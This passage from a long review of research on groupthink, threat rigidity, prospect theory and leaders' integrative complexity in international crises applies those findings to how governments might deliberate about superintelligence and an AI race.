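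Tetlock and his colleagues also estimated the strength of each link in Janis's chain. They found strong links from structural and procedural faults to concurrence-seeking, from concurrence-seeking to the symptoms of groupthink, and from those symptoms to a defective decision process. The links from cohesion and from a provocative situation were weak. Esser concluded from this study and McCauley's that situational factors, including time pressure, did not predict groupthink.

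Ten decisions is a small sample for testing such a complicated model. The historians also knew how each decision had turned out, and Janis may have relied on some of the same accounts, so his classification and the Q-sorts were not fully independent. The result concerns only groupthink, so time pressure could still make decisions worse by leaving people too little time to compare their options.

Studies of single decisions also lacked a comparison. James Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer coded 88 statements from the official report on the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart, killing its crew. They counted twice as many signs of groupthink as signs against it, and the proportion rose in the last 24 hours before the launch. Aldag and Fuller objected that groups normally converge on a solution as a decision approaches. By contrast, Esser describes an analysis of the jury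 in the drug-trafficking trial of the car maker John DeLorean that found five of the seven antecedents of groupthink but no symptoms. The other two antecedents were absent because no leader promoted one solution and the jury followed a methodical procedure.

### Laboratory tests

Experimenters can vary one antecedent at a time, which is impossible in historical case studies. Esser reviewed eleven laboratory studies of groupthink and a few related experiments. The table shows his results for the antecedents in Janis's original list.

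| Antecedent | Studies | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Directive leadership | 5 | Four supported the theory and one was mixed |
| Poor decision procedures | 4 | Three gave some support and one found no effect |
| Cohesion | 7 | Two found no effect, one only an opposite effect, and four weak or mixed support |
| Insulation | 1 | Mixed |

Matie Flowers ran one of the earliest of these experiments in 1977. She asked groups of students to solve problems at a fictional school and trained their leaders either to push for their own solution or to invite discussion. Some groups were made up of friends and others of strangers. Groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts, but friendship made no difference. In 1985 Carrie Leana compared students who had worked together for 15 weeks with strangers. She too found that groups with directive leaders discussed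 fewer solutions. The strangers withheld more information than the established groups, contrary to Janis's theory.

A meta-analysis of nine experiments by Brian Mullen and colleagues found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality. It did find signs that cohesion might harm decisions in large groups whose members were bound by personal liking rather than commitment to the task. This is closer to Janis's idea of a pleasant inner circle, but the pattern comes from a small set of studies.

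John Courtright's 1978 experiment came closest to combining cohesion with time pressure. He told some groups that their members were compatible, that they needed to cooperate and that time was limited. These groups voiced the least disagreement, but their solutions were no worse than those of other groups. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, note that few experiments had produced the bad decisions the theory was supposed to explain. Flowers had not measured decision quality.

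### Experiments with a real threat

In most of these experiments, the only threat was a crisis in the story the students read. In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (1992), Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues gave participants something of their own to lose.

In the first experiment, the researchers divided 180 undergraduates into 60 groups of three and asked them to solve a problem on a factory line. An ageing worker called Joe can't keep up, and unfinished instrument panels pile up at his station. The researchers scored solutions from 1 to 7. Hiring more workers, although the case says none are available, scored 1. Removing Joe, the solution groups usually settle on, scored 3, and rotating everyone through the stations each hour scored 7. Removing Joe stood in for the leader's favourite in Janis's theory because it was an obvious option that a careful group would look beyond.

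The researchers threatened half the groups with embarrassment. They placed a video camera in the room and said that they would show tapes of badly functioning groups in classes and company training sessions. They told the other groups that the case was only a pilot. To create cohesion, they gave half the groups a name and badges, and asked members to spend five minutes listing what they had in common. The remaining groups listed their differences. The average scores were:

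| | Low cohesion | High cohesion |
|---|---|---|
| Low threat | 2.32 | 3.40 |
| High threat | 3.87 | 2.39 |

The threat lowered the average score of high-cohesion groups by about one point, as Janis would have expected, but raised that of low-cohesion groups by about one and a half. The high-cohesion groups under threat and the low-cohesion groups without it both did significantly worse than the low-cohesion groups under threat, but their difference from the high-cohesion groups without threat could have been due to chance.

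Awkwardly for groupthink theory, groups with neither threat nor cohesion decided as badly as those with both. Turner and colleagues cited Janis's earlier suggestion that such groups may bargain to win instead of working on the problem. They also noted that these groups lacked the motivation that either threat or cohesion can provide. Both explanations are plausible, but the team did not test them further. If lack of motivation explains the result, making people feel safer won't necessarily improve a long deliberation about superintelligence.

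The checks on the experiment also gave puzzling results. Members of the named groups did not report more cohesion than members of the other groups. The two kinds of group that decided worst reported the most threat, 2.47 and 2.38 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.99 and 2.01 in the other two. Feeling threatened may have done more harm than the camera itself, which would fit George's view of threat as a judgment. But the 2.38 came from groups without a camera and did not differ significantly from any other score.

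A second experiment, with 72 students, tested only the method of creating cohesion. The named groups scored higher on two established questionnaires, though again not on the original questions. The method therefore probably worked, and the original questions were too crude to detect its effect.

In the third experiment, all 41 groups received the cohesion treatment. The average score was 3.66 without the threat and 2.17 with it. Other threatened groups heard background music. The researchers told them it would probably disrupt their work, though an earlier trial had shown that it had no effect on performance. These groups averaged 3.68, but reported feeling at least as threatened as the groups without music.

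Turner and colleagues concluded that close-knit groups decide badly under threat because members are protecting the group's image. People who expect to fail sometimes create an obstacle they can blame, and music gave some of the threatened groups a ready-made excuse. Threatened groups took about 26 minutes without music and 29 with it, compared with 20 for unthreatened groups, so they were not simply rushing.

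These are the best experimental results for Janis's claim that threat and cohesion together can harm decisions, but they support only part of his model. The cohesive groups under threat should have shown every symptom of groupthink, yet their symptoms were not the strongest. In the first experiment, threatened students even said they were slightly less annoyed by dissent. The experiments threatened the group's reputation, and officials who fear blame for a failed policy on superintelligence may react similarly, but the experiments did not test how people respond when they fear for their lives.

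### Objections to the theory

Aldag and Fuller argued that researchers who study mainly failures can't learn what causes failure, because the same features may be just as common in successes. Starting from known failures also risks outcome bias. Belief in the chosen option and pressure to reach agreement are common in ordinary groups, and agreement is useful when the majority is right. Apparent conformity may also be a political calculation, as when a minister supports the president's plan in public to protect her career or save her influence for another issue.

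McCauley's findings partly support this last point. He concluded that in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions, members went along in public without being privately convinced. Janis had mostly assumed that members of such groups came to believe in the decision.

In 1998, Roderick Kramer questioned Janis's reading of the same two cases. By then, historians had declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that Janis had lacked. Kramer concluded that the desire to preserve the group had mattered less than Janis thought. In his view, Kennedy and Johnson judged their options mainly by the political consequences, and above all wanted to avoid losses that would damage their reputations. If that is right, a more open discussion might have given Kennedy better information about the invasion without changing what he was trying to avoid.

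*Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) offers another explanation, a "runaway norm" by which members tried to outdo one another in extreme action against an enemy. It also points out that Nixon's group nearly succeeded. If the cover-up had worked, Watergate would probably not be on a list of famous failures, even though the same people would have made the same decisions.

The model is also hard to measure. *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) counts 24 variables and finds that researchers have adequately tested only a few. Esser describes a commercial questionnaire with five questions for each symptom, which 284 people completed. Reliability is the extent to which answers to questions about the same thing agree, and psychologists usually want it to be about 0.7. It was 0.70 for the whole questionnaire but only 0.02 to 0.46 for the separate symptoms.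 The questionnaire may have measured something about the groups, but it could not distinguish the eight symptoms.

Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the model's predictions in a single experiment in 2000. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, reports that two results supported the theory, seven were significant in the opposite direction and 14 were not significant. With 23 tests and the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about one significant result. Park found nine, which suggests that many of the variables are related, but often in ways Janis did not expect.

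Groupthink became popular without much help from this research. Turner and Pratkanis counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in its first 25 years. Fuller and Aldag (1998), in *Organizational Tonypandy*, called groupthink an unfortunate episode in research on group problem-solving. They thought the theory survived largely through faith and reinterpretation after the event, since people can find groupthink in almost any decision once they know it failed. Aldag still held this view in 2022 and thought the shortage of research had, if anything, become more obvious. He mentions that Dominic Cummings, a former adviser to the British prime minister, used the word "groupthink" 15 times in evidence to Parliament about the Covid-19 pandemic.

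### What survives

Defenders reply that the tests were too few and too crude to settle the matter. Esser thought it was too early to accept or reject the theory, and valued it mainly for the ideas it had inspired. He also argued that groupthink is a syndrome, which an observer can recognise even if some symptoms are missing. For example, a group with no opponent has nobody to stereotype, so it would not show that symptom.

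Turner and Pratkanis distinguish three readings of the theory. On the strict reading, groupthink occurs only when all the antecedents are present, and on the additive reading, it gets worse with each one. They found no published evidence for either and preferred a liberal reading, in which the effects depend on the particular combination of antecedents. This fits the evidence better but makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any mixture of results is compatible with it. Janis's own standard was stricter. Aldag and Fuller quote his 1989 statement that practically all the symptoms must be present, along with the antecedents and the defects.

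Paul 't Hart revised Janis's theory by distinguishing groups that avoid a problem because they expect to fail from groups that become reckless because they expect a great success. This recklessness can arise without a threat. A government that believed it was about to win an AI race might be more prone to this overconfidence than to the defensive reaction Janis described.

The best-supported part of the theory, which is narrower than any of these readings, is that a group tends to consider fewer alternatives and share less information when its leader pushes a favoured option. There is also some evidence that poor procedure suppresses disagreement. Both the historical comparisons and the experiments support the importance of directive leadership and poor procedure. Aldag and Fuller accept that the evidence for directive leadership is the most consistent, but object that a leader who closes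 off discussion will reduce the number of options almost by definition. Their objection is weaker for information sharing, because the definition of a directive leader doesn't require colleagues to keep facts to themselves. In three of the leadership experiments, the researchers measured sharing by giving each member facts that nobody else had and counting how many were mentioned.

Neither factor depends on a deadline, so a council with several years to decide about superintelligence could still narrow its options at the first meeting if the chair announced a preference. The council might not notice that it had done so. In Leana's experiment, groups with directive leaders tended to accept the leader's solution, but their members privately agreed with it less than members of other groups did.

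## How organisations respond to threat

Janis regarded a leader who pushes a favourite option as a fault found in only some groups. In 1981 the organisation researchers Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton suggested that threat itself concentrates influence among a few people. They made this part of their threat-rigidity hypothesis, which they applied to individuals, groups and whole organisations.

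According to Psych Safety's summary of *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, when something endangers an organisation's vital interests, its members take in less information because they attend to fewer matters and use fewer channels of communication. At the same time, control shifts to fewer people, higher in the hierarchy. Both changes make the organisation more likely to fall back on its dominant response, which is whatever it has learned to do best.

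A hypothetical public-health agency has practised for influenza but faces an unknown virus. Its alarmed officials watch the figures they already collect and have no time to consider a district nurse's report of odd cases. The director takes over decisions that regional offices used to make. The people most likely to notice that the virus is unusual now have the least influence, and the agency carries out its influenza plan.

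Whether this is a mistake depends on the virus. If it spreads like influenza, the agency has acted quickly on a plan that works. But if people can pass it on for a week before they feel ill, isolating the sick will fail. Cases then rise, officials feel more threatened, and they enforce the same plan more strictly.

Staw and his colleagues thought that returning to a successful routine could be right when conditions change gradually, but that rigidity makes the threat worse when conditions change so radically that earlier learning no longer applies. Later work makes a similar distinction. *Strategic Response Hierarchies as Reaction to Environmental Threat* (1994) suggests that organisations meet familiar threats with ready-made responses, which they try in a predictable order. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, a review for emergency managers, concludes that habitual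 responses sometimes work but often fail against a large, unforeseen, new threat.

Staw and his colleagues also predicted that threat can divide an organisation, a part of their hypothesis that people often forget. In their account, members close ranks behind their leader if they blame an outside enemy and expect to win. If they blame their own organisation's failings or expect to lose, cohesion falls, leaders lose influence and dissent appears. A government that discovered a rival's secret superintelligence project might therefore unite around its existing policy, but its ministers might start to quarrel if its own laboratory had lost control of a system.

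### The evidence behind the hypothesis

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton based their argument on earlier research and collected no new data. Much of their evidence about individuals came from stress experiments of the 1940s and 1950s. For groups they used research on cohesion and conformity, and for organisations, studies of crises and cutbacks. They acknowledged that these fields used overlapping but not equivalent ideas of threat and control, which made their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked. A person's narrowed attention and a ministry's centralised decisions may look alike but have different causes. In Laycock's experiments, threatened people became less likely to repeat a choice, which is a reason to doubt that the pattern holds for individuals.

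Driskell and Salas describe the claim that control becomes centralised under threat as one of the propositions that organisation researchers cite most, and they find a version of it in Hermann's work from 1963. Centralisation could happen because leaders seize decisions or because frightened subordinates pass them upwards. The second would be a form of the defensive avoidance that Janis and Mann described, and a reform that only restrained leaders would not help much with it.

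Staw and his colleagues also suggested that threat, rather than cohesion, might start groupthink, because every failure from which Janis built his theory involved an external threat. McCauley later found that external threat was also high in the decisions Janis admired, which is evidence against threat as a complete explanation.

Newer evidence on groups fits the hypothesis better. *Why a threat state during a task conflict may be detrimental* describes three studies of groups whose members disagreed about a task. It distinguishes a threat state, in which people feel that a situation demands more than they can cope with, from a challenge state, in which they feel equal to it. Members in a threat state held more rigidly to their first opinions and processed information with more bias. These studies suggest that disagreement does a group less good when the people who disagree feel overwhelmed,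 though people often assume that it protects the group by bringing more options into the discussion.

### The opposite prediction

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, seems to contradict threat rigidity. It says that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as last year's profit, and that each further unit of gain or loss matters less to them than the one before. In a common version, the value v of an outcome x is:

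v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × |x|^0.88 for losses

The factor of 2.25 means that a loss hurts more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases.

Suppose a newspaper's advertisers are moving to the internet. If the owners carry on and trim their costs, they will certainly lose €40 million. If they stake the company on an untried online service, they have a 50% chance of losing nothing and a 50% chance of losing €84 million. The gamble is worse on average, because its expected loss is €42 million. But the formula gives the certain loss a value of −57.8 and the gamble a value of −55.5, so prospect theory predicts that the owners will gamble. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, which would favour the gamble slightly more.) If the same sums were gains, the certain €40 million would have a value of 25.7 and the gamble 24.7, so the owners would choose the certain gain.

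Threat rigidity predicts that owners facing a loss will cut costs. It also predicts that head office will take over the budget, managers will stop listening to the few employees who understand the internet, and the company will respond as it did in previous downturns.

A third theory, the behavioural theory of the firm, agrees with prospect theory for a different reason. It holds that managers set a target and look for new solutions when results fall short of it, which researchers call problemistic or failure-induced search. For example, a newspaper that meets its profit target would leave the internet alone until a bad year prompted someone to explore it.

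Researchers have argued for decades over whether adversity makes organisations search for new approaches or become more rigid. De Schryver, in *A Revisit to the Cultural Research Methodology*, thinks the debate persists because most studies looked only at organisational risk-taking, which is rare, and neglected the conservative activities that fill most people's working days. If a struggling company launches one risky product and tightens a hundred procedures, a researcher who studies only the launch will conclude that adversity made the company bolder.

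### Losing resources and losing control

Prospect theory and threat rigidity may both be right if they concern different kinds of loss. *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change* (George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2006) connects prospect theory with the loss of resources and threat rigidity with the loss of control. On this view, someone who expects to lose money takes risks to avoid the loss, while someone who feels they are losing control returns to familiar routines to regain it. Kahneman and Tversky asked people about money or lives and told them the options and the odds, whereas the people in the chaotic crises that Staw and his colleagues reviewed did not know what their actions would lead to.

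Two of their examples show the difference. A university that might lose funding adopted new budgeting practices. Activist organisations that wanted to keep control took on the conventional structures and procedures their many constituents expected.

Managers can show both tendencies. In interviews that James March and Zur Shapira published in 1987, managers agreed that missing a target justifies taking more risk. But they also thought risk was more acceptable when ample assets made them confident that they weren't losing control of the organisation's future.

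*Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* (Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber, 2001) tested the distinction by separating the dimensions of threat that belong to each theory. Threats had the effects that earlier work had predicted, and the organisations' characteristics altered those effects as expected, but opportunities did not have the predicted effects. The study therefore supports the reconciliation for losses, which matter most in a crisis, but not for gains.

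The two kinds of loss often occur together. A company with less money usually has less control over its surroundings too. Elizabeth George and colleagues report that managers' ratings of the two correlated at between 0.50 and 0.56 in earlier research, so they shared roughly a quarter to a third of their variation. In a theory it did not test, the team proposes that managers who cannot tell which kind of threat they face will respond to both by separating what they do from what they show in public. A government in this position might publicly keep to an agreement that allows only tool AI while quietly paying for research towards superintelligence.

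### Newspapers, bookshops and telephone companies

In a 2005 study of how newspapers responded to digital media, Clark Gilbert suggested another way to reconcile the theories. He distinguished resource rigidity, a failure to change what an organisation invests in, from routine rigidity, a failure to change how it uses those investments. According to ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, Gilbert concluded that managers would move money to the change if, and only if, they saw it as a threat. But the same perception made their routines more rigid, so a newspaper might pay for a website and then fill it with articles it had already printed.

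If Gilbert was right, higher spending is a poor sign that an organisation has adapted. A government alarmed by superintelligence could multiply its safety budget but give the money to the same offices, which would buy more of the tests they already ran. The response would look bold to someone who saw only the budget, even though the testing had stayed rigid.

König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2021), in *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*, tried to replicate Gilbert's findings with long-run data on companies in German book retailing and European mobile telecommunications, but found important anomalies. The companies' behaviour made more sense if managers judged separately whether they stood to gain or lose and how much control they had, whereas Gilbert had treated threat and opportunity as opposite ends of one scale. The table shows what the revised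 theory implies about investment.

| What managers expect | Control they feel | Investment in the new field |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Low | Stays rigid, and routines can become more rigid as a result |
| Loss | Moderate | Increases |
| Loss | High | Stays rigid |
| Gain | High, and the change seems especially relevant | Can increase |

Three hypothetical booksellers expect to lose customers to online shops. The first thinks nothing can stop the online shops, so she sees no point in spending money on a website. The second thinks he can still catch up, so he builds one. The third is sure she can win her customers back whenever she likes, so she does not build one. This explanation of the third case is a guess at why a strong sense of control would prevent investment, but it resembles what Janis and Mann call unconflicted adherence.

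The revised theory contradicts Gilbert by holding that a threat is neither sufficient nor necessary to free money. Threatened managers must also feel a moderate degree of control, and managers who expect a gain can free money too. Gilbert thought that threat made investment less rigid and routines more rigid, but König and colleagues found that expected loss and low control could make both more rigid. That may be because employees have little chance to learn new ways of working if nobody pays for anything new.

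FORRT's *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia*, an entry in an index of replications, lists this as the only replication of Gilbert's study and classes the outcome as mixed. Like Gilbert's original theory, the revised theory comes from case studies, so it still has to be tested on companies outside those studies. Both teams did agree that a separate unit could help an established company experiment with the new field.

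### A natural experiment

Surveys and case studies can't easily show that threat causes rigidity, because a company may have got into trouble by being rigid in the first place. *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms' R&D Dynamism* (Asija and Ringov, 2025) avoids this problem by using a threat that the companies had not brought on themselves.

Under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, an American court can stop an employee from joining a competitor if the new job would inevitably lead the employee to use the old employer's secrets. Fourteen states rejected the doctrine at different times. After each rejection, firms in that state had more reason to fear that their researchers would take valuable knowledge to a rival. Asija and Ringov compared these firms with others whose legal protection had not changed, using data on listed manufacturing companies from between 1991 and 2015.

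The threat reduced R&D dynamism, which is roughly how readily a firm changes its research and development. The reduction was larger in firms with more competition in their product markets, and smaller in firms with spare money or more absorptive capacity (the ability to recognise and use outside knowledge). This pattern fits a theory that people become rigid when they feel unable to cope.

A less psychological explanation is that managers may sensibly start fewer new projects if employees can leave with a discovery, because the discovery is then worth less to the firm that paid for it. Competition would give managers more reason to do this, since a rival would profit more from the secret. They might have considered every relevant fact and consulted widely before deciding. To tell prudence from threat rigidity, researchers would need to know what information the managers used and who made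 the decision, as well as what happened to R&D.

This looseness is a general problem in the literature. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than four decades of research on threat rigidity and found that it often departed from the theory's assumptions and core arguments. Researchers in many fields had used the theory, but few had developed it. The review calls for work on which threats produce rigid responses, in what circumstances, and how the effects unfold over time and between individuals, groups and organisations. Without that work, the theory gives no firm estimate of how strong a threat must be to make an organisation rigid, or how long the rigidity lasts.

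### Is superintelligence a familiar threat?

In the theory's terms, a threat is familiar if what people learned from earlier threats still works. Parts of the AI problem are familiar in this sense, because governments have long experience of keeping up with rivals, guarding secrets and checking whether others obey treaties. A state that suspected another of secretly training a forbidden system could choose from well-practised responses, some of which might work.

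Superintelligence is a novel threat. No government has had to control something far more capable than its own experts, so none has learned which safeguards would work. Staw and his colleagues expected rigidity to do the most harm in situations like this, where earlier learning no longer applies.

The familiar parts may make the novel part harder to recognise. A defence ministry that sees superintelligence as one more weapon will want to build it first, because that is how it has learned to deal with weapons. Threat would strengthen this habit even if the winner of the race could not control what it had built. A drug regulator's best-learned response to a possibly dangerous product, by contrast, is to withhold approval until the maker has tested it, and sticking rigidly to that rule might protect people from new dangers as well as old ones. The theory therefore does not predict whether threatened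 institutions will build superintelligence or refuse to. That depends on which institution is in control when leaders feel threatened, and on what it has practised.

Prospect theory's prediction depends on where leaders set the reference point. If they take their country's technical lead for granted, they will see a rival's progress as a loss and may gamble on a hurried project to recover it. But prospect theory was built on choices with known odds, and nobody knows the odds for superintelligence. Ord's one-in-ten estimate is a judgment, not a measured frequency. Elizabeth George and colleagues apply threat rigidity to dangers like this, where the odds are unknown and control is doubtful. They add that when uncertainty and possible loss are both extreme, prospect theory's predictions come to resemble those of threat rigidity.

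Leaders who feel that they are losing control of AI are therefore more likely to fall back on what they know than to try something new. However, the bookshops and telephone companies suggest that leaders who expect a serious loss but still feel moderately in control may be willing to fund an unfamiliar remedy, such as a new way to inspect another country's data centres. They may then run it in the old way, as Gilbert's newspapers did.

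## What comparisons of many international crises show

Most of the evidence on threat rigidity comes from companies. To find out whether governments respond to threat the same way, political scientists and psychologists have compared international crises. Some studies examine leaders' words to see whether their thinking becomes simpler as danger grows. Others rate how carefully governments made their decisions and check whether careful governments got better results.

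### The documents of 1914

Ole Holsti concluded from the papers of statesmen in 1914 that, under stress, they saw few choices for themselves and more for their adversaries. Stress may not be the whole explanation, because options did disappear that summer as armies mobilised, and a statesman who reported having fewer choices may have been right. Mobilisation explains less well why he saw more choices for his adversary, whose options were disappearing too. The 1914 crisis ended in war, so it can't show on its own whether leaders think differently in crises that end peacefully. To find that out, researchers need a measure they can apply to many crises.

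### Scoring how leaders think

Researchers comparing crises have most often measured integrative complexity, which scores a text from 1 to 7 on what *Assessing Integrative Complexity at a Distance* (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, 2003) calls differentiation and integration. Differentiation means recognising more than one legitimate view of an issue, and integration means relating those views to each other, for instance by weighing a trade-off. In the invented examples below, a minister speaks after hearing that a rival is secretly training a forbidden AI system.

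| Score | What the passage contains | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One view, without qualification | "They have cheated, so we must restart our own programme today." |
| 3 | Two legitimate views, not connected | "Restarting would protect us if the report is true. On the other hand, inspections might show that it is false." |
| 5 | Two views and a connection between them | "If we restart, they will turn the inspectors away, so we would gain speed and lose our best chance of learning the truth." |
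| 7 | A general principle that explains the connections | "Agreements last while each side can check on the other. Restarting would weaken the checks and give them a reason to cheat, which would make us trust them even less, so we should judge each response by what it does to inspection." |

Even-numbered scores are for passages that show signs of the next level without reaching it. The score measures how people think, not what they conclude, so an argument by the minister for restarting the programme could score at any level.

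Researchers normally pick at least five paragraphs at random for each leader and period, then average the scores. Paragraphs scoring 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 would give a leader a score of 2.0. Before scoring, researchers remove names and dates as far as possible and shuffle the paragraphs, so that scorers who know a war followed are less likely to let that influence their scores.

Two main accounts describe how the complexity of people's thinking changes in a crisis. According to the disruptive stress account, severe and prolonged stress makes thinking simpler. According to the cognitive manager model, complex thinking uses up time, energy and attention, so good decision-makers think only as complexly as a problem warrants. On this model, a serious new problem should make their thinking more complex.

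Suedfeld (2010), in *The Complexity Construct in Political Psychology*, combines the two. When a problem has no simple solution, complexity rises and then levels off. If the problem becomes too severe and exhausts the person's resources, complexity falls, and the person looks for a simple way out, such as attacking the opponent. This model is plausible but hard to refute, because a rise, a steady score and a fall can all fit it unless researchers say in advance when a leader's resources will run out.

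The American Civil War general Robert E. Lee is an example of this fall in complexity. His average score was 4.60 at the battle of Antietam in 1862 and 1.50 at Spotsylvania in 1864, when his army was short of men and supplies. As soon as he decided to surrender, his complexity rose to a new high and stayed there for the rest of his life. The rise looks like recovery from strain, but his score late in the war may also have been low because he had almost no options left to weigh.

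### Crises that ended in war and crises that did not

In 1977 Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock compared five crises, scoring leaders for complexity early in each crisis and again at its climax. Complexity fell in the two crises that led to war, in 1914 and in Korea in 1950. It held steady or rose in the three settled without war: the Agadir crisis of 1911, the Berlin blockade of 1948 and the Cuban missile crisis. Several countries and some leaders appeared in both groups, so differences between nations are unlikely to explain the result.

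Five crises is a small sample, however. If complexity had fallen in two of them for reasons unrelated to war, there would still be a one in ten chance that those were the two that ended in war. Later research also supports the pattern. Suedfeld, Tetlock and a colleague found that Israeli and Arab speeches at the United Nations became markedly simpler in the few months before major wars in the Middle East.

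A fall in complexity may therefore warn of war, but the reason is less clear. Stress may simplify leaders' thinking and make them miss a peaceful solution. Or leaders may decide on war for other reasons, and then no longer need to consider both sides. Research on surprise attacks fits the second explanation better, because complexity fell among the leaders planning to attack but not among their targets. This is not a clean test, though, because leaders who don't see an attack coming have no reason to feel stressed by it.

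Leaders may also speak simply on purpose, to convince an opponent that they won't give way. Psychologists call this impression management. If it explains the fall in complexity, leaders should sound simpler only in public, whereas stress should simplify their private statements too. Suedfeld and colleagues list two studies that found this difference and three that didn't. They also mention that novelists, scientists and presidents of the American Psychological Association wrote less complexly in periods of acute danger to society, even about unrelated subjects, which is difficult to explain as a message to an enemy. If a deliberation about superintelligence involves the wider public, a frightening period could simplify the thinking of people outside government.

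The Cuban missile crisis is one of the cases in which public and private statements differed. Guttieri, Wallace and Suedfeld (1995), in *The Integrative Complexity of American Decision Makers in the Cuban Missile Crisis*, scored statements by Kennedy administration officials from before, during and after the crisis. On the whole, the officials maintained moderate complexity even at the most dangerous moments. Their private statements were significantly more complex than their public ones. The supposed hawks and doves did not differ significantly in complexity.

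During the crisis, complexity first rose as officials recognised how serious the problem was and weighed solutions, then fell as no settlement appeared and options ran out. A comparison of two broad phases, like the one in the 1977 study, could miss this pattern. President Kennedy and his brother Robert, who knew of a secret arrangement to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, did not show the later fall. Perhaps they coped better because they could still see a way out, as Janis and Mann's model would predict, but two people are too few to test this.

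What leaders say in public can differ from what they say in private. In an AI race, officials who read only a rival's public statements might conclude that its leaders had stopped considering alternatives when they were still discussing them privately.

Complex thinking also isn't the same as good thinking. At the Munich conference of 1938, Hitler outmanoeuvred the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, although Chamberlain's thinking was more complex. Suedfeld and colleagues argue that a plain refusal may be the best answer to a stubborn or hostile adversary, and that complex thinking can delay that refusal or make it less clear. A high complexity score suggests that a leader has noticed more than one view, so it is partly relevant to Janis and Mann's first symptom, the incomplete survey of alternatives. It doesn't measure whether the leader's facts were right or whether anyone had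 made a contingency plan.

### Complexity in 142 crises

A much larger analysis, *The integrative complexity of the heads of government*, covers crises from 1918 to 2019 that involved the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union or Russia. Of these 175 crises, 142 had enough text to use. The texts come from a collection of 1.3 million paragraphs by 95 heads of government. That was too many to score by hand, so a computer program called AutoIC scored them.

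The median score during a crisis was 1.93. On the human scale, a 2 means the speaker qualifies an opinion without developing an alternative. The lowest score was 1.29, for the United States in the Gulf of Tonkin crisis of 1964, and the highest was 2.58, for Britain when Germany sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936.

The analysis asked three questions:

| Question | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
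| Does complexity predict whether a crisis begins two months later? | −1.07 | 0.010 |
| Is complexity different in crises that begin with violence? | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| Is it different when the threat is to a country's existence or of grave damage? | +0.11 | 0.01 |
| Does complexity during a crisis predict a more forceful response? | −0.81 | 0.04 |

The second question has two rows because the analysis considered violence and the gravity of the threat together.

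Crises tended to follow periods when leaders' complexity scores were low. If −1.07 is an ordinary logistic coefficient, a leader whose score is half a point lower has about 1.7 times the odds of entering a crisis. This could be because leaders who think simply are worse at reaching compromises. Relations may also have been deteriorating already, and the tension could explain both the simple language and the crisis.

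In the third row, complexity was slightly higher when a country faced grave damage or the end of its existence. This is the most surprising result, because the disruptive stress hypothesis predicts the simplest thinking under the gravest threats. The analysis adjusted for each leader's lifetime average, so the result isn't just due to which leaders faced such threats. It fits the cognitive manager model, in which people think harder about problems that matter more. Of the four threat categories in the analysis, the one in this row is closest to what people fear from superintelligence.

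But the effect is small, less than a tenth of the gap between the lowest- and highest-scoring crises. Differences in preparation might also explain it. People score higher when they have prepared a text than when they speak spontaneously, and a leader may prepare more carefully for a speech about national survival than for one about a trade dispute.

The final row covers responses, ranked on a four-step scale from words or inaction to violence. Leaders with lower complexity responded more forcefully, but the link was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for how the crisis began and how grave the threat was. A violent attack may make a leader both speak more simply and respond more forcefully.

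The computer scoring is another reason for caution. In 2010 Suedfeld wrote that several attempts to score integrative complexity by computer had failed. He compared human scores with those of a program other than AutoIC, which counted words such as "possibly" and "certainly" to measure a related trait. The two sets of scores agreed weakly at low levels of complexity and hardly at all at high ones. Only the human scores followed the rise and fall of tension between Georgia and Russia around their 2008 war. AutoIC may do better, but scoring errors could hide real changes in complexity or, if the style of a speech affects its score, show changes that did not happen.

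### Does a careful process lead to a better outcome?

To find out whether a careful process helps, Herek and colleagues compared 19 international crises that American presidents faced between 1947 and 1973. For each crisis, they recorded which of Janis and Mann's seven symptoms of defective decision-making were present. Outside experts rated the outcome's effect on vital American interests and on international conflict. Decisions with more symptoms tended to turn out worse for the United States and were more likely to increase conflict.

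One strength of the design is that the outcome ratings didn't depend on the researchers' own opinion of the process. Its main weakness is the small sample. If a study of 19 crises found a correlation of 0.5 between faulty process and bad outcomes, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.78, so the true correlation could be close to zero or very strong. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) analysed 300 international crises from 1963 to 2019. With a sample of that size, the same correlation would have an interval from 0.41 to 0.58.

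#### The dispute over Cuba

*Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered* (Welch, 1989) challenged the study using its best-documented case, the Cuban missile crisis. Welch argued that new evidence showed the sources Herek, Janis and Huth had used for that case were incomplete. He also questioned their conclusions and their criteria for a good process. *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, their reply in the same issue, defended their work.

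The Cuban missile crisis was only one of the 19 crises, so rating it differently need not change the overall pattern. But if the sources were misleading about the crisis historians know best, the sources on the others may be even less reliable. Welch's objection to the criteria is more serious because it applies to every case.

Scholars still disagree about how well Kennedy's advisers decided. McCauley thought they rushed the decision to make some kind of military response but then chose carefully which kind, so a rating would depend on which decision the rater had in mind. A 2026 conference paper, *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, rejects Janis's high opinion of the group and argues that faulty premises guided it throughout. Most of the seven symptoms concern how thoroughly a group searched its options, so a rater could easily miss a false belief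 about the opponent that everyone in the room shared.

#### Stress compared with organisation

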